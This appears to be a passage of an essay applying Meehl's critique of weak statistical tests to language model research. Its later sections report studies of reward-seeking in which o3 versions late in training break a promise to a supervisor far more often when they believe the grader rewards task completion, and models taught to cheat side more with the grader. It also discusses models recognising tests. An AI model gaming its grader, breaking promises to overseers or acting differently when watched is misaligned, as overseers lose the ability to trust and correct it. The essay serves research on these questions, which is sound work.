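Meehl wrote that the ten factors make it "impossible to tell" what a box score proves, but also that a mildly positive score is "not totally worthless". The calculation supports the second, weaker statement. Its numbers are plausible but invented, so it shows that box scores can mislead badly, not how often they do. It still shifts the burden of proof to reviewers who rely on a box score, who ought to have some reason to think that the factors are small or known in that field.

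As further evidence, Meehl noted that about 300 doctoral candidates and perhaps two dozen eminent psychologists had heard the argument over twenty years, and none had produced a good answer. He concluded that if the argument was wrong, the mistake must be very deep and subtle. But students may not be the best people to find their professor's mistakes, and the missing 0.85, a simple error, still got into print.

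### A box score for deference

The same calculation works for the imagined study of deference, in which thirty models answer an agreeableness questionnaire and then hear false claims from users. All the values here are invented for illustration. Suppose that the theory of a general disposition to defer is true, and that its premises have these probabilities:

- The questionnaire reflects the disposition: 0.50. This is low because models' descriptions of themselves have often been poor guides to their behaviour.
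- A model that endorses a false claim is deferring and doesn't simply believe it: 0.80.
- The LLM judge can tell endorsement from politeness: 0.80.
- Nothing else works systematically against the correlation: 0.70.
- The researcher tested the models under the conditions described: 0.95.

If these are independent, the probability that they all hold is 0.21. When they all hold, the true correlation is 0.50, and a one-sided test on thirty independent models has a power of 0.89. When any of them fails, a background correlation of 0.30 remains, mostly because of differences in general capability, and it goes in the predicted direction three times in four. A study then succeeds 36 per cent of the time, the same rate as if the theory were worthless.

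Overall, a study of the true theory succeeds about 47 per cent of the time. If a quarter of the failures are published, the true theory's box score is 78 per cent and the worthless theory's is about 70 per cent. Among 20 published studies, that means about 16 successes for the true theory and 14 for the worthless one. If crud could raise only the worthless theory's success rate, as in Meehl's version, the true theory's box score would be 48 per cent, far below the worthless theory's.

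The result depends heavily on the background correlation. The last column gives the likelihood ratio for a literature with 14 successes in 20 published studies.

| Background correlation | True theory's box score | Worthless theory's box score | Likelihood ratio for 14 out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60% | 31% | about 350 |
| 0.30 | 78% | 70% | 0.7 |
| 0.50 | 91% | 89% | 0.4 |

A reader starts at even odds on a theory and then sees 14 successes out of 20. If the reader knows that the background correlation is 0.10, this result should make them almost certain that the theory is not worthless. If the background correlation is 0.50, it should lower their confidence in the theory from 50 to about 30 per cent.

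## Meehl's remedies and how far language model research can apply them

Meehl thought critics were entitled to attack a bad method without having a better one. He made some proposals anyway, but admitted that the clearest were negative, such as stricter rules about what journals accept.

### Predicting more than a difference

To counter the crud factor, Meehl wanted researchers to work out from a theory how large an effect should be. A single value is best, but a range is still much better than "there ought to be a difference". Researchers who can't predict a range can at least set a minimum share of the variation that a theory should explain, and give low priority to theories that explain less. Meehl allowed exceptions, such as a weak correlate of a mental illness that might serve as a genetic marker.

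A theory that is too weak to predict specific numbers may still predict the shape of a curve, or where it turns. In Meehl's own work on classifying people, the theory couldn't predict any observed value, but it implied that two values calculated from the observations would be equal. Deriving such predictions takes some mathematics, and Meehl's department had recommended mathematics courses to its undergraduates since 1951 with negligible results.

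The same approach can work for language models. Suppose someone thinks that general capability is the only thing connecting models' scores on four benchmarks. This doesn't imply any particular correlation, but it does imply that

r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second scores, and so on. Each correlation is the product of two scores' correlations with capability, so both sides multiply the same four numbers. If those numbers are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, each side comes to about 0.30. The researcher doesn't have to measure capability to check this, though with only a few dozen models the two sides will differ somewhat by chance.

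### Scoring a prediction

In an addendum, Meehl sketched an index of how much a result supports a theory:

C = (1 − D/S)(1 − I/S)

S is the range of values the result could have taken, and I is the width of the interval the theory predicts. D is the distance by which the result misses that interval, or zero if it falls inside. The first bracket is larger when the prediction is more accurate, and the second is larger when the prediction is riskier.

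Suppose a result could lie anywhere from 0 to 100. One theory predicts 20 to 30, and the result is 34, so the theory scores (1 − 0.04)(1 − 0.10), or 0.86. Another theory predicts only that a different result will be above 50, and it is right, so it scores 0.50. A box score would count the first theory as a failure and the second as a success.

Meehl suggested averaging the index over a theory's studies and breaking it down by type of evidence to see where the theory needs amending. He doubted whether anyone could construct a satisfactory index.

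One difficulty is that the choice of S is partly arbitrary. The table shows the scores for two predictions about a correlation that turns out to be 0.4.

| Range of possible correlations | Theory predicts 0.1 to 0.3 | Theory predicts a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| −0.2 to 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| 0 to 0.6 | 0.56 | 0 |

A correlation can in principle be anything from −1 to 1, but the last row is more realistic in a field where almost everything correlates positively. Predicting a positive correlation then gets no credit, which seems right. Knowing the usual size of correlations in a field would make the choice of S less arbitrary.

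The index also scores precise but wrong theories too highly. If the result had been 70, the theory that predicted 20 to 30 would still have scored 0.54, more than the theory that correctly predicted "above 50". If every result from 0 to 100 were equally likely, the prediction of 20 to 30 would score 0.66 on average. A score of 0.86 is therefore less impressive than it looks, and readers should compare it with what an arbitrary interval of the same width would score.

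### Reporting more, and testing less

Meehl wanted researchers to aim for a power of 0.9 or better, because low power adds to the uncertainty when the auxiliary theories are already doubtful. For a correlation of 0.35, this takes about 82 subjects instead of the 62 needed for a power of 0.8. He also wanted reviewers to mention power whenever they discuss a negative result.

Meehl thought researchers had an ethical obligation to publish their pilot studies, and he asked journals to reserve a section for very short reports of negative ones. Otherwise, students would keep repeating pilots that had already failed elsewhere. He also wanted editors to require a successful replication before publishing a finding, except when the study is extremely expensive, the disease is very rare or the procedure is dangerous.

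Articles should report means, standard deviations and confidence intervals, and show how far groups overlap. For clinical tests, Meehl wanted to know what share of one group reaches the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the other. Suppose patients score 0.48 standard deviations higher than healthy people, on average. About 96, 68 and 21 per cent of them will reach those percentiles, compared with 90, 50 and 10 per cent of healthy people. With a large sample the p-value would be tiny, but the groups overlap too much for the test to be used for diagnosis.

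Meehl was less sure about large studies to estimate the crud factor in each field. A theory should be judged against the crud factor rather than zero, so even a rough estimate would help. But researchers would have to decide how broad a "field" is, and measure many different things in a great many people without any theory in mind. Meehl leaned slightly towards thinking such studies worthwhile.

The proposal Meehl found hardest to put to students was that some good theories can't be tested yet, and that it is arguably wrong to spend taxpayers' money pretending they can. In the 1830s the philosopher Auguste Comte thought it obvious that nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of, since nobody could put a star on a balance, but spectroscopy later made it possible to work this out from their light. If someone had guessed the structure of DNA forty years before Watson and Crick, chemists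 couldn't have tested the guess, because they couldn't yet measure the four bases precisely enough. Meehl believed that well over half of the doctoral dissertations meant to test an interesting causal theory in soft psychology couldn't do so.

One question of this sort may be how a leading model would behave if it were certain that nobody was testing it. The question is meaningful, but researchers can't easily make a model certain of that when it suspects almost every test.

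### What psychology has adopted

Oktar (2024), in *Psychology remains marginally valid*, says that since 1990 psychologists have used more diverse samples, collaborated more internationally and conducted more meta-analyses, but calls progress slow. Replication has also become more common, as the attempt to repeat 100 experiments showed. Registered reports deal directly with selective submission and editing, though in 2021 they were still rare.

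Statistical power has improved less than one might hope, even in careful work. A study with the median correlation and sample size from the review of 93 preregistered studies would have a power of about 0.75. It would need about 50% more participants to reach 0.9.

These reforms mostly concern how researchers run and publish studies, and do little about weak predictions. A journal can accept a registered report whose only prediction is that honest people are happier, and the crud factor could easily make that prediction succeed. Oktar uses the same example, and argues that behaviour has so many interconnected causes that comparing a result with zero is uninformative. Lying to hide a surprise party may make someone happy, and bluntly leaving a partner may make someone sad, so an experiment with a few scenarios can't establish a general law. Researchers also can't simply chain the findings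 of separate meta-analyses together. If honesty raises happiness and happiness lowers blood pressure, it doesn't follow that honesty lowers blood pressure.

Oktar blames the slow progress on what he calls the junior researcher's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if researchers took the time to build comprehensive theories, but those who quickly publish flashy findings get the citations and the jobs. He cites Meehl's recommendations as having, in Meehl's words, a "negligible chance" of a hearing. But Meehl said this only of his advice to stop judging academics by how much they publish, which is the problem Oktar describes.

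### Repeating a study of a language model

Meehl's demand for replication is much easier to meet when the subject is a program. A researcher can rerun a study overnight, and others can rescore the published logs. Anyone could use the answers that Desai and colleagues released for their 53 models to make a first estimate of the crud factor for a given kind of benchmark.

Some researchers already follow advice like Meehl's. In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, Baek, Lee and Shin (2026) analysed 16,447 requests for advice and found six dimensions in how people phrase them. They set 24 criteria before testing whether they had named the dimensions correctly. The results met 20 of the criteria, supporting five of the six names and refuting the other. They also relied on effect sizes instead of p-values, and checked how well their dimensions would have replicated in scrambled data. Scrambling destroys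 every real correlation, though, so the baseline is zero correlation rather than crud, the weak correlations Meehl expected between almost any two variables.

Rerunning a study requires the same model, but companies update hosted models and eventually withdraw them. After two years, the original model may no longer be available. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem, but the strongest models usually aren't among them.

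Reruns also can't supply more independent models. With 53 models, a researcher has a power of 0.9 only for correlations of about 0.43 or more. If the independent units are the 31 families in that panel, the minimum rises to about 0.55. Tests of many theories about dispositions therefore can't meet Meehl's standard if they rely on correlations across finished models.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

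Experiments on training can get around this limit. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, ran such an experiment on models trained by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. A model may learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which they call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, researchers cannot tell the two apart from the model's behaviour.

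The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs. They had a language model write thousands of fake memos, news articles and papers. In one set, OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code and its leadership prefers another, and in the other set these preferences are reversed. They trained one copy of the model on each set, then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If both copies write code in the style that their documents say the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's supposed preference over the leadership's. The documents described what people and graders like but not what models do, so the model couldn't simply be imitating behaviour it had read about.

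Stating the preference in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might not believe it or might recognise a test. An earlier version of the method, which changed beliefs about only one party, failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership endorsed EU law, and adopted the style. Setting two parties against each other rules out this kind of inference.

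Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They blamed that model's training rather than their method. Meehl worried about this kind of excuse, but the researchers had some evidence for it, because the lean had shrunk during development as they made the training longer and more varied.

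They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 programming tests, later versions sided more with the grader. This increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. Results changed comparatively little for conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and EU law. These conflicts provide the kind of baseline Meehl asked for, since they show how much the measure moves when the theory doesn't predict a change.

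The most striking result comes from a test of honesty in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needs that tool to finish its task. This table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

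The crud factor can't explain why two copies of the same late version behaved so differently, because the researchers chose which beliefs each copy received. The comparison between early and late versions is weaker evidence because, like Meehl's study of introverts and extraverts, it tests whether an experimental effect depends on an existing difference between the subjects. Two stages of one run differ in far fewer ways than two companies' models do, but later versions are also more capable and reason at greater length, so they might absorb or recall the documents better. Højmark and colleagues checked several such explanations and found none that adequately accounted for the rise.

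### One run is a sample of one

All four versions came from a single training run, and another run might have turned out differently. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order and let it choose its own rewards. Some of the models claimed to have feelings, and one identified itself as the Guardian Angel of China. Runs with a fixed grader probably diverge less, since the grader applies the same standard to every run, but measuring how much less would take more than one run.

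Outsiders can't repeat the o3 experiment without OpenAI's help, but they can try the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after a similar kind of reinforcement learning. vigji (2026) did this during a course, in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, and the effect didn't appear. Reward-seeking may not be a general result of such training, Olmo may have had too little of it, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs. Because vigji published the code, the documents, the trained weights and every output, others can investigate the last possibility without starting again.

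Researchers can also vary the training. Højmark and colleagues compared two open models with copies that had been taught to cheat through reinforcement learning. On one question of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Both results agree with the prediction that such training makes models more sensitive to the grader. A theory that predicted the size of the rise would also have had to explain why it was about four times as large in gpt-oss-120b as in Kimi K2.5.

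### Towards numerical predictions

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, attempts a more quantitative theory. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for describing the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It aims to give researchers measurements for testing arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

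*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* shows how exact such a description can be in a small artificial setting. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology:

Tₜ₊₁ − Tₜ = Cov(ωₜ, s)

T is the average level of a trait at a given step of training, s is how strongly each answer shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which the step multiplies that answer's probability. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the answers that gain probability tend to show the trait. Suppose a model flatters the user 20 per cent of the time, and one step raises this to 30 per cent. For the flattering answer, s is 1 and ω is 1.5, while s is 0 for the other answer. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.2, or 0.10, which equals the rise in flattery.

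The agreement is no evidence for a theory, however, because the equation is true by definition. Calculating ω requires the probabilities after the step, which already determine the result. A perfect match would score 1 on Meehl's index, but the score would be meaningless because no other result was possible. The equation is still useful for finding out *why* a trait spread, for example because it happened to accompany answers that earned rewards for other reasons. It becomes a risky prediction only when someone estimates the covariance in advance.

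*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to predict in advance that more varied training should make reward-seeking more likely to emerge. By itself, this prediction specifies only a direction, so it is no more precise than the ones Meehl complained about, but researchers can test it by assigning models to more or less varied training.

The toy model goes further and predicts the shape of a curve. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training must be for it to prevail, and the required variety plotted against the initial rarity is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales. So if making reward-seeking ten times rarer doubles the variety required, making it another ten times rarer should double the requirement again. Meehl wanted this sort of prediction from theories that can't yet supply numbers, but so far this one describes only the toy model.

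Researchers already fit numerical laws to capabilities. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Toshev (2026) trained 849 models of four sizes while varying their training tasks, and derived a formula that predicts how well an agent will handle new tasks. No comparable formula exists for a disposition such as reward-seeking. A modest start would be to measure the disposition in three saved versions of a model, fit a curve to the results, and publish a predicted interval for the fourth version before testing it.
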